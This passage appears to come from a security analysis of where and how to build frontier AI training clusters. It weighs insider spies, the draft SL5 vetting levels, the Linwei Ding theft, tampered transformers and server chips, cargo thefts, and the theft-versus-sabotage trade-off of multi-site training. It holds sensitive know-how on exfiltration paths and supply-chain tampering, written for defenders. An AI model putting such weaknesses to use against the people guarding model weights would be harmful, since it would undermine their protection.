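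The laboratory's own security did not catch Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass. After the war, American codebreakers found traces of Fuchs and Hall in Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and helped the FBI identify Gold, who led it to Greenglass. Hall never faced charges. Historians did not publicly identify a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

Los Alamos is a better comparison for the theft of algorithmic secrets than for the theft of weights. Nobody can memorize 2 terabytes of weights or write them down on paper, so a cluster's owner can stop some thieves by searching people at the exits and controlling portable drives. Those measures would have done little against Fuchs, who understood the bomb well enough to describe it.

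### Who has access to a cluster

| Group | Usual workplace | What they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Offices, often in a city | Algorithmic secrets and sometimes weights |
| Operators | The cluster | Running machines, drives, power and cooling |
| Guards | The cluster | Doors, keys and alarms |
| Vendors | The cluster, on short visits | The machines they install or repair |
| Builders | The cluster, for months or years | Walls, cables and building plans |

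Moving the cluster does little to stop spying by researchers, who know the most valuable secrets and mostly work elsewhere. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts in RAND's study of algorithmic secrets rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Employees can also leak secrets by accident, for example in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

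Guards also need oversight. In 2004, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks before a drill. The guards were cheating rather than spying, but their cheating meant the drill could not measure how well they would respond to a real attack.

Vendor technicians are hard to vet because the vendor, rather than the developer, decides whom to send. A technician may also visit many companies' sites, so recruiting one technician could give a foreign intelligence service access to several clusters.

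### Builders outnumber everyone else

The Department of Energy's job estimates for Paducah, 8,000 in construction and 600 permanent, work out at 13 builders for every permanent worker. Suppose that one worker in 5,000 would agree to help a foreign intelligence service. If each worker's decision is independent, the chance of having at least one such person among n workers is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ

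If one worker in 5,000 were a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be about 11% among 600 permanent workers and about 80% among 8,000 builders. The true rate is unknown, and it may differ between the two groups because a spy agency would rather recruit one operator with access to model weights than a dozen builders. More than 8,000 people could also pass through the site during construction, because crews change as the work moves from foundations to wiring.

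Most builders leave before any model weights arrive, but they can still hide something in the structure, pass on its plans or damage it. In 1985, the US government stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow because Soviet builders had hidden listening devices throughout the structure. American workers later replaced the top floors, and the embassy opened in 2000, 21 years after construction began. An AI developer probably couldn't wait that long for a building free of hidden devices.

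Builders can also commit sabotage. In December 1982, Rodney Wilkinson planted explosives at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant for the African National Congress. He was working on the plant's construction, so he had a reason to be inside and didn't have to get past the guards. Nobody died, but the attack delayed the plant's opening by about 18 months.

The risk is greatest when a developer starts training in the first buildings while crews are still finishing the others. The draft SL5 standard requires an escort for anyone in a protected area who lacks the highest internal clearance. If one escort could watch ten builders, 8,000 builders would need 800 escorts, more than Paducah's permanent staff. The developer would therefore have to fence off the construction site from the finished buildings and give each its own entrances, power and network cables. A large, empty site has more room for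 this than a converted warehouse in a city.

### Staffing a remote site

Remote sites have fewer qualified people nearby, so an employer may have to bring in specialists, rely on contractors or accept weaker applicants. Remoteness could reduce turnover among local people, because few other employers pay as well, but increase it among specialists who moved there for the job and may soon want to leave.

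Turnover matters because every replacement is another person to vet. Suppose a site keeps 600 permanent positions filled for ten years:

| Share of staff replaced each year | People with access over ten years | Chance of at least one spy at 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 11% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 30% |
| 40% | 3,000 | 45% |

A developer that cuts turnover from 40% to 20% reduces the chance of a spy among its staff by a third without improving its background checks, so better pay, housing and schools could count as security measures at a remote site.

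People in a small community may notice a colleague's sudden wealth or an unfamiliar visitor sooner than people in a city would. But reporting a colleague is harder when the families are neighbors and everyone depends on the same employer. In January 2014, the US Air Force suspended 92 officers, about half of the missile crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, from nuclear missile duty. They had cheated on proficiency tests, or had known about the cheating and not reported it. All of them had passed the military's screening for people who work with nuclear weapons.

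Nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) against assuming that an organization will recognize warning signs and act on them. They also argue that disgruntled employees are a security problem. Loneliness, long shifts and resentment of a distant head office could therefore add to the insider risk at a remote cluster. Little evidence exists on the size of this effect, because the known cases come from very different workplaces and employers often keep such cases secret.

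Some odd behavior is harder to notice at a remote site. Staff there regularly travel home or to the nearest city, as they did at Los Alamos, so a trip to meet a foreign contact may look like ordinary leave. An outlying site may also get security tools later than headquarters does. Edward Snowden was working at an NSA site in Hawaii when he took the agency's files. In 2013, officials told Reuters that the NSA had not installed its latest monitoring software there because the site's network connection was too slow.

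### The SL5 sensitivity levels

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage one employee can do. An employer assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for people with custody of the weights. Each level adds checks and duties:

| Level | Vetting | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
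| SenL-3 | The same form | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Report travel and follow two-person approval rules |
| SenL-5 | The same form and interviews | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The employer repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also repeats them when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern. Repeated checks are better than a single check at hiring, but Hall began spying about nine months after arriving at Los Alamos, before even a 13-month check would have been due.

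The draft also limits what people can do after they pass. At least one of the two people who approve a sensitive operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. Two people must always be present in a Red Zone, and both need SenL-5 as well. Keeping two people in one Red Zone around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or between eight and nine full-time workers before leave and illness. A campus with eight separate Red Zones would need about 67.

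Those workers would be especially hard to find at a remote site. A small team would also weaken the two-person rule, because the same people would often work together and might become close friends or stop checking each other. NIST's catalog of security controls suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, but rotation helps less with only nine people.

Compartments like those Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for algorithmic secrets would have limited what Fuchs and Hall could learn at Los Alamos, but they might also have slowed the bomb's design. A developer racing its rivals faces the same tradeoff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to be sharper for algorithmic secrets than for model weights, because protecting secrets affects how people talk and write every day.

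Monitoring can catch some of what vetting misses. Under the draft standard, it ranges from occasional criminal-record checks and account reviews at the lower levels to close scrutiny of everything SenL-5 staff do on the most restricted systems. A single team combines information from security, legal and personnel departments and can suspend someone's access. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), which deals with nuclear security, says AI could help by running around the clock and spotting patterns that people miss. It also warns that AI could disrupt work, treat employees unfairly, invade their privacy and give attackers another system to target.

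### What a private employer may not do

Thiergart and colleagues call their levels the strongest feasible private version of government clearances. But an ordinary employer has to follow laws that were not written with foreign spies in mind:

- A federal law from 1988 bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, which US intelligence agencies use routinely. This may be a small loss, because the tests are unreliable.
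- Employers generally can't reject people because of their national origin. A developer can investigate an applicant's ties to a foreign government, but it can't simply exclude everyone born in China.
- California voids most agreements that stop former employees from working for a competitor. This could limit the restrictions that SenL-5 staff accept after leaving, though they would still have to keep trade secrets.
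- Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans, and employees can sue over violations. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

A developer can therefore avoid some of these limits by choosing another state, but not the federal ones. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to check foreign citizens and staff in offices abroad to an equivalent standard.

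Within these limits, a company can still improve how it runs its checks. Gekker and colleagues recommend that AI companies hire security officers with experience running clearances.

### Would another site have stopped Linwei Ding?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google's offices in Sunnyvale, California, stole secrets about AI training clusters without having to enter one. Google hired him in 2019 to help develop software for its AI data centers and gave him access to confidential information about them, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

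Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets to a personal cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips, the equipment that connects them and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During this period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

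Google missed several chances to catch Ding, The Wire China reported from the trial. Its software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If such a system wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, investigators would have 60 false alarms to check every day. In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. He told an investigator on a video call that he had no other job. He also signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

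Ding was in China during that call. An intern was swiping his badge in California to make it look as if he was at work, and Google did not notice that his laptop was abroad. The intern testified that it was not unusual for employees to swipe badges for one another. Google learned of Ding's company later that month, after someone outside Google reported a presentation he had given in Beijing. The FBI searched his home the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

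In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the judge also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

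The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The following month, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

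Ding was an amateur. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the secrets to anyone else. Google still took about a year and a half to discover the theft. Ding advertised the stolen technology to investors, which a trained agent would probably have avoided.

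Moving Google's data centers would have made no difference, because Ding copied the documents from the company's internal network. Moving his office to a remote site would not by itself have stopped him from uploading the files, though it might have made his absences more obvious. The indictment says he spent nearly five months in China from October 2022.

An air gap would have blocked those uploads. Limits on second jobs and a duty to report travel, like those in the draft SL5 standard, would have given Google more reason to question him. Comparing badge records with laptop locations would have exposed the December trip. Google could have taken all of these measures in Sunnyvale, without an isolated site.

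None of these measures would have stopped Ding from leaving with what he had learned at work. In 2022, his business partner in China asked whether Google's internal documents were confidential. Ding replied that they were, but that a person's knowledge was not confidential after they left the job.

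## Can the choice of site reduce the risk from tampered equipment?

The choice of site can reduce the risk from tampered equipment only after the equipment leaves the factory, and mostly after it arrives. Fences and stand-off distance don't stop a transformer or server with a hidden flaw, because it arrives in a delivery that the guards expect. A good site can offer room to store and inspect equipment, trustworthy people to install it, and a power supply that needs less of the riskiest machinery.

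### From the factory to the rack

| Step | What an attacker could do | What the site's owner controls |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Build in a hidden flaw, or delay the order | Very little, except through the contract |
| Transport | Steal a shipment, or alter it and send it on | The carrier, the route and any escort |
| Storage | Reach equipment that nobody is using | Nearly everything on site, much less in a rented warehouse |
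| Installation | Alter parts or settings during ordinary work | Nearly everything |
| Repair | Bring in a bad part | Access and supervision, though the vendor often chooses the part |

The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is meant to give the owner influence over security at the factory. The main contractor would pass security terms on to its subcontractors, and suppliers four or five steps removed would be checked. Suppliers' staff who have access to critical designs would need vetting. If no supplier is safe enough, the developer might have to commission its own version of a part.

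A developer spending billions of dollars can probably get such terms from a server company, but it has less leverage over a transformer maker that already has years of orders to fill.

### Proven and suspected tampering

Several states have tampered with equipment on its way to a target or after it arrived. None of the proven cases below involves a frontier cluster, and the best-known claims about Chinese equipment in data centers and power grids remain unproven.

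| Case | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriters at US diplomatic posts in the Soviet Union, 1984 | Soviet devices recorded what staff typed | Proven: the NSA took the typewriters apart |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, 2010 | Malicious software in the control system damaged about 1,000 centrifuges | Proven: researchers analyzed the software |
| American network equipment, 2010 | The NSA intercepted shipments and added surveillance devices | Proven: a leaked NSA document describes it |
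| Management chips in Hewlett Packard servers, 2021 | Hidden software repeatedly erased the servers' drives | Proven: an Iranian security company recovered it |
| Hezbollah's pagers, 2024 | Israel hid explosives in thousands of pagers | Proven: the pagers exploded |
| Supermicro servers, 2018 | Bloomberg reported Chinese spy chips on circuit boards | Disputed: the companies denied it, and nobody has produced a chip |
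| Chinese-made transformer, 2019 | The US government diverted it for inspection | Suspected: the findings are secret |
| Chinese-made inverters, 2025 | Reuters reported undocumented radios inside some of them | Suspected: their purpose is unclear |

Buying American equipment would not have protected the NSA's targets, because the agency altered equipment after it left the factory. A part's route to the site therefore matters as well as its country of origin.

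### Transformers and inverters

Harris and Harris assert that the overwhelming majority of substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, but they give no count. The Energy Department has estimated that the United States imported about 80% of its large transformers in 2019, but most came from countries other than China.

A Korean transformer may still contain Chinese parts, so the claim about components could be right. But only electronic parts, such as monitors and the controls for cooling and voltage, could receive a command, so an owner with limited time should inspect those before the steel core or porcelain insulators.

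Harris and Harris also write that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers, citing a report by the Christian Broadcasting Network. The best-known case is the transformer in the table, which was bound for a federal substation in Colorado when the government sent it to Sandia National Laboratories. A former National Security Council official later said that inspectors had found hardware that would let someone in China switch the transformer off. The government has not published the findings, so "known" is too strong for a claim that outsiders cannot confirm.

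Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Reuters reported that radios had been found in some inverters, citing two unnamed people who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many inverters were affected. A radio might be there for maintenance, but it could also let someone bypass the owner's network defenses.

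Reuters also reported that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers. If that is right, an ordinary maintenance connection could make an inverter dangerous even without a secret part. The owner can remove such a connection at any site.

### Server management chips

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors temperature, power and faults. It keeps working when the server is switched off, and it has access to the low-level software that starts the server. Anyone who controls it is therefore well placed to spy on the server or sabotage it.

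ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of the world's management chips, according to Harris and Harris, and has claimed a similar share itself. Harris and Harris point out that the chips are in every Nvidia DGX server, although they are easier to swap in newer Blackwell systems. They expect Chinese intelligence to target ASPEED, and they want an American alternative.

The concentration makes ASPEED an attractive target, but it isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with its chips. The publicly known problems are accidental flaws, not factory implants. In 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw in two generations of ASPEED chips that could let software on the server take control of the chips. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in management software from the American company AMI. That flaw would also have affected an American chip running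 the same software.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep a model secret even if an attacker controls the server around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this because their memory protection depends on the server's main processor. Better chips would help against theft much more than sabotage, since a compromised management chip might still be able to shut the server down.

### Building control systems

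Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run a data center's pumps, coolers and electrical switches. Harris and Harris consider them an underappreciated risk, though they acknowledge that the controllers come from a wider range of suppliers than management chips do.

The attack on Natanz shows that an isolated site can still be sabotaged. The plant was partly underground, heavily guarded and cut off from the internet. The malicious software first infected outside Iranian companies and probably reached the plant through them. It targeted controllers made by Siemens, a German company that had nothing to do with the attack.

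A false command to the cooling system could stop a cluster in minutes, because liquid-cooled chips heat up fast. The owner can reduce the damage with protections that contain no software, such as a thermal switch that cuts power before the chips overheat. Separate control systems for each building also help, unless technicians update them all from the same laptop.

### How the Moscow embassy was spoiled

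The listening devices in the new US embassy in Moscow arrived inside concrete parts that Soviet companies had cast off-site, where the Americans could not watch the work.

After the United States stopped work in 1985, officials spent years arguing about whether to demolish the building. In December 1991, the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador plans of the devices, but the Americans couldn't be sure the plans were complete. They eventually replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, using materials shipped under guard, and kept the lower floors for unclassified work. The reconstruction cost about $240 million.

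That sum is less than 1% of the cost of the Abilene campus. But the remedy worked because the embassy needed only a few secure floors. A training cluster handles its model in nearly every data hall, so a developer that found devices in the concrete might have to abandon whole buildings.

### Equipment thefts in 2026

Equipment is exposed to theft before it reaches a site. In the fall of 2026, a truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California. The shipper had expected a truck with that logo (Bild, 2026, *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware*). The pallets never reached Fort Worth, Texas, and investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County. Oakland police confirmed that they were investigating a grand theft (Brink, 2026, *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*).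 Experts cited by ABC News called the theft sophisticated (*$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist*, 2026).

Two other loads were lost despite escorts. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, describes the loss of $13 million of equipment that was bound for a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, with an unmarked police escort. A $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared in much the same way. TechSpot reports that in April, thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules between Mississippi and Texas.

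Police sometimes recover stolen equipment. In June, investigators near Chicago found a trailer of data center equipment worth $1 million that had been reported stolen in Florida (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*).

All of these thefts seem to have happened in transit or storage, not inside a guarded data center. Across all types of cargo, warehouses and distribution centers were the most common targets in the third quarter of 2026, followed by truck stops, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026).

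Estimates of the total loss are rough:

| Estimate | What it covers | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | AI data center equipment stolen in transit since June 2026 | NBC drew it from industry leaders and investigators |
| More than $150 million | AI equipment, since the security firm Overhaul began tracking it | Overhaul's own tally |
| $718.9 million | All cargo in the United States and Canada, January to September 2026 | CargoNet's estimate from 2,072 reported incidents |

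Wilkins reports the NBC figure, Rogelberg reports the Overhaul figure, and Claims Journal reports the last one. The first two probably include some of the same thefts, so adding them could count those thefts twice. Both also rely partly on people who sell protection against theft.

CargoNet's total involves some guesswork as well. Its average loss of $448,456 comes only from incidents with a documented value. If every incident had cost that much, the total would be:

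2,072 × $448,456 ≈ $929 million

CargoNet must therefore assign smaller losses, or none, to many of the others. FreightWaves cautions that many cargo thefts go unreported and that thefts involving AI equipment are a small subset. Testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) also describes the full scale of cargo theft as hard to measure.

Even a $100 million loss would be only about 0.3% of the cost of the Abilene campus. The delay could hurt a developer more than the loss. CargoNet told Fortune (2026) that disruption can cost several times the value of the stolen equipment.

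These thieves apparently wanted goods to resell. A spy with the same access would want the shipment to arrive on time, because a missing truck would prompt an investigation. Since a spy would want tampered equipment to reach the developer, the developer should treat any recovered equipment as compromised.

A site closer to the supplier gives both kinds of attacker less opportunity. Oakland to Fort Worth is about 1,700 miles by road, and federal rules generally limit a truck driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long break. At an average of 60 miles an hour, one driver needs more than 28 hours and two overnight stops. Using two drivers who take turns could avoid those stops and would cost much less than moving the cluster.

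### Room to inspect what arrives

The draft SL5 standard calls for physical inspection, checks for counterfeits and tests of a sample of AI chips before the developer accepts them. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip tests mainly to confirm that security features work, not to find every hidden device.

Sampling is much better at finding widespread tampering than a single bad machine. Take a cluster with 10,000 racks whose owner fully inspects 300 of them, or 3%. If an attacker has altered m racks, the chance that at least one is in the sample is roughly:

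1 − 0.97ᵐ

| Altered racks | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |

If inspectors can recognize the tampering, they would probably catch a saboteur who needs to disable many racks at once, but they would probably still miss a spy who needs to tamper with only one.

Inspecting every rack would take a lot of space and time. If each rack takes a team four hours, 10,000 racks would take 40,000 team-hours, or about five and a half months for ten teams working around the clock. The teams could do much of this during construction if the site has a secure building ready before the data halls.

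That building would need strong protection. If 20 racks arrive each day and each waits two weeks, 280 are in storage at any time, worth $840 million at an assumed $3 million per rack. A site with plenty of land can put this building inside its own fence, while a cramped city site might have to rent a warehouse elsewhere and add another truck journey.

Skilled inspectors can still miss tampering. Some of the bugged typewriters in the Soviet Union had been in use since 1976. To find the devices, the NSA removed about 11 tons of equipment from the embassy and X-rayed it in Maryland. Hezbollah reportedly put its pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious.

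Harris and Harris also doubt that screening can defeat a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control every step from mining to installation. No choice of site can provide that control, and establishing it would take longer than any developer could wait. Inspection is still worthwhile because it forces an attacker to use better-hidden devices and risk exposing them.

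Installers with security clearances are easier to find near Washington or a nuclear weapons plant than in most remote areas.

### Spare parts and simpler power

Spare parts protect a developer against slow deliveries as well as damage. Harris and Harris predict, but have not documented, that China will quietly keep more generators and transformers for its own data centers, so that American buyers see only lengthening delays. A spare transformer would be useful whatever caused the delay.

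A spare also lets the owner disconnect a suspect transformer and examine it while the spare takes its place. Without a spare, the owner has to choose between trusting the transformer and stopping the cluster. The spare should come from a different supplier if possible, because two transformers from the same batch could have the same hidden flaw.

The choice of site affects how easily an operator can replace a tampered transformer. Transformers are often made to order, and a spare must match the voltage and capacity the site needs. An operator is more likely to be able to borrow a spare from a utility if the site connects to the grid at a voltage that is common in the area.

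The power source also determines how much equipment the owner has to trust. Solar panels in a sunny place produce, on average, about a quarter of their maximum output. A campus that uses one gigawatt would therefore need about four gigawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. If each inverter handles four megawatts, the panels alone need:

4,000 ÷ 4 = 1,000 inverters

Gas turbines don't need inverters to produce alternating current, so a gas-powered site can avoid most inverters. It still relies on the turbines' control systems, which manufacturers often monitor remotely. The battery systems that keep servers running during a power cut also contain inverters. A cluster used only for training could manage with fewer of these battery systems, because it can restart from a checkpoint after a power cut.

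## Is one large site safer than several?

Several sites withstand sabotage better than one if each can keep training when the others stop, but every extra copy of the model gives thieves another place to steal it. If a training run needs all its sites at once, splitting it also makes a stoppage more likely. The strictest protection against theft may rule out training across distant sites, because the sites have to keep sending each other the model or updates about as large.

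### Why developers split a training run

Developers train across sites mainly because they can't get enough power in one place. In October 2025, Microsoft opened a data center in Atlanta that works with one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory*). Microsoft had finished the first Wisconsin data center by June 2026 (WisBusiness, *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant*, 2026). The company attributes the distance to the availability of land and power, and says its AI network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber (Microsoft, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*). A signal takes at least six milliseconds to travel between the sites.

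OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google trained Gemini across several sites, according to Lockwood in *Multicluster training*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the exact distances aren't public. Meta has trained on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings since Llama 4. In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) expect power limits to spread Meta's future runs across regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart.

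Sites usually divide the work through data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. After every step, the sites combine their results and update all the copies together. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, points out that a delay anywhere leaves the rest of the chips idle. A site that goes offline has the same effect, so two sites that train this way depend on each other.

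### Sites that can carry on alone

Google DeepMind has tested a way to make the sites self-sufficient. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central synchronizer regularly collects a piece of the model from whichever learners respond, combines the versions and sends the result back. The synchronizer can continue with a single learner, and a learner that has been absent for a long time can catch up by copying another's state.

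In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work. A conventional run reached 58% if it could drop failed chips and continue, and 27% if it couldn't. The resulting models scored about equally well on standard tests.

The largest model in those tests had 9 billion weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions. Both are far smaller than a trillion-weight model. Most of the simulated failures were brief, whereas an attack could disable a site for six months. The tests are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that a frontier developer could lose a whole campus without trouble.

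The synchronizer needs protection too. It holds the latest combined model, and if an attacker disabled it, the learners could keep training for a while, but their models would diverge.

### Outages and thefts at three sites

Assume that each site has a 5% chance per year of an attack that disables it, and a 5% chance of a theft of whatever part of the model it holds. These figures are invented, and for now the sites are independent, so an attack on one makes an attack on another no more likely. For three sites:

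P(all three) = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

| Design | Chance that training stops completely | Chance that a thief gets the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 5% | 5% |
| Three interdependent sites, each with a full copy | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Three interdependent sites, each with a third of the model | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Three self-sufficient sites, each with a full copy | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

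Three self-sufficient sites almost eliminate the risk of a complete stoppage but nearly triple the risk of theft, because each holds the whole model. Giving each site only a third of the model almost eliminates the risk of theft, because a thief has to rob all three, but nearly triples the risk of a complete stoppage. Pipeline parallelism makes this split possible by having each site run some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. Li and colleagues found that it suits some models made of many specialized parts, but it can be slower for others. Splitting the model would protect it only if the developer also avoided storing complete checkpoints at any one site.

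The 0.0125% is the chance of losing all three sites, but losing even one would reduce a developer's computing power. If the developer split a single cluster into three equal parts, it would still lose 5% of its computing power on average. Instead of a 5% chance of losing everything, it would have a 13.5% chance of losing exactly one-third and a much smaller chance of losing more. To keep running at full speed after losing one site, it would need three sites that each had half the required computing power, or 50% more equipment in total.

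Interdependent sites can also recover faster than the table suggests. If the developer's software allows it, the surviving sites could resume training from a checkpoint at a lower speed, which might shorten a stoppage from months to hours or days.

More sites also need more guards. A nuclear plant needs 42 full-time guards to fill its ten armed posts, so three sites with the same protection would need 126. A developer that spread 42 guards over three sites would probably raise the risk at each above 5%.

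### When one attacker can reach every site

Attacks on separate sites are often not independent, as the strikes on Yandex and Amazon showed.

Suppose that each site's 5% risk includes a 1% chance of a campaign that disables all three together. The chance of a separate attack on each site is then about 4.04% in a year without such a campaign, and the chance of losing all three is:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0404³) ≈ 1.01%

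That is about 80 times the earlier figure of 0.0125%. Adding seven more sites would barely help if the campaign could reach them too, because the result can't fall below 1%. The developer would gain more by making its sites differ, for example by using separate power grids and suppliers and by locating sites several countries away from the likely attacker. Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites share a design, which saves engineering work but means a flaw at one probably exists at the other.

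Thefts at different sites can also be correlated. If one stolen password opened all three sites, they would be a single target for a hacker, and the chance of theft would stay at 5%. The 14.3% figure fits thefts that need someone on site, such as a technician with a portable drive, much better than theft over a network.

### A link fast enough for training is fast enough for theft

According to AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*, the machines in a training run usually send each other model information, such as weights, rather than training data. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, the learners sent the model in 24 pieces, one at each step, so anyone who could read a learner's traffic would have a nearly complete copy after 24 steps.

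Encryption prevents this as long as the keys and equipment are secure. But the speed of the link removes the protection of a slow exit. For the 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples:

| Link | Speed | Time to send a full copy |
|---|---|---|
| A limited connection out of an enclave | 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, in simulation | 0.84 gigabits per second | 5.3 hours |
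| Conventional training, in simulation | 198 gigabits per second | 81 seconds |
| Microsoft's AI network at full capacity | 400 terabits per second | 0.04 seconds |

A model that large would probably need faster links than those in the simulations. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues acknowledges that limiting how fast data can leave the enclave works only if the model is much larger than anything that has to leave. Training across sites does not meet that condition, because the model itself, or an update of similar size, has to leave.

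The draft keeps each weight enclave in a single facility and doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves, so these updates would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across sites infeasible.

They suggest, speculatively, that sites doing reinforcement learning could get around the problem by exchanging weight updates once a day on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. The attempts are mostly text, which is small enough to send over a slow link, so only the weight updates would need a courier.

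Ordinary pretraining would be much harder to run this way. At the 4.8 seconds per step that Epoch AI calculated for a future run, a daily exchange would come every 18,000 steps. The Decoupled DiLoCo tests exchanged each piece of the model every 24 steps, 750 times as often. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would still train well with gaps that long between exchanges.

The disagreement is about whether encryption can protect a long cable from a state attacker. For less sensitive traffic between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even this would be enough for links between enclaves, and they ask for evidence. If it is enough, the ban on direct connections is stricter than necessary. Otherwise, a pair of sites like Microsoft's could not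 train a protected model together at SL5.

Two devices in series also give the link two points of failure. The devices block all traffic when they fail, which protects against theft but can interrupt a training run. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for them.

### What happens if the link fails

Short interruptions may do little harm to a training run designed to tolerate them. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites training a model with only 22,000 weights. When each site missed 2% of the exchanges, the final error rose by 0.8%, which was within the margin of uncertainty. Missing 10% in short outages raised it by 2.4%. When sites missed more than a fifth of the exchanges in long outages, the error rose by 15.9%.

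Corrupted data was far more dangerous than missing data. In one run with a language model of 70 million weights, errors in about one in a million of the most important bits ended the training. The receiving site therefore has to detect and discard damaged or altered data. These simulations were small, so they don't establish how much disruption a frontier run could survive.

The power supply at each site also matters. Microsoft's Atlanta site relies on highly available grid power instead of some of the usual backup equipment, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture*. Its target of 99.99% availability allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. That may be reasonable for ordinary failures, but an attack on the grid connection could cut power for much longer. If a training run needed both sites, the chips in Wisconsin would sit idle too.

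### Speed and cost

Splitting a training run between distant sites need not slow it much. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and kept more than 96% of the speed it had achieved at one site. That test used only about 3,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a much larger case, a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites connected by a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Each step would take about five seconds to compute and less than a quarter of a second to synchronize, so synchronization would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

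Those figures make the case for splitting a run look stronger than it is for security. They don't include guards, shielding or vetted staff at 23 sites, or protection for 4,800 kilometers of cable. Epoch AI does list more points of failure, more complicated checkpoints and a separate set of permits for each location among the drawbacks. If all 23 sites had to work, and each had the same independent 5% yearly risk as before, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be:

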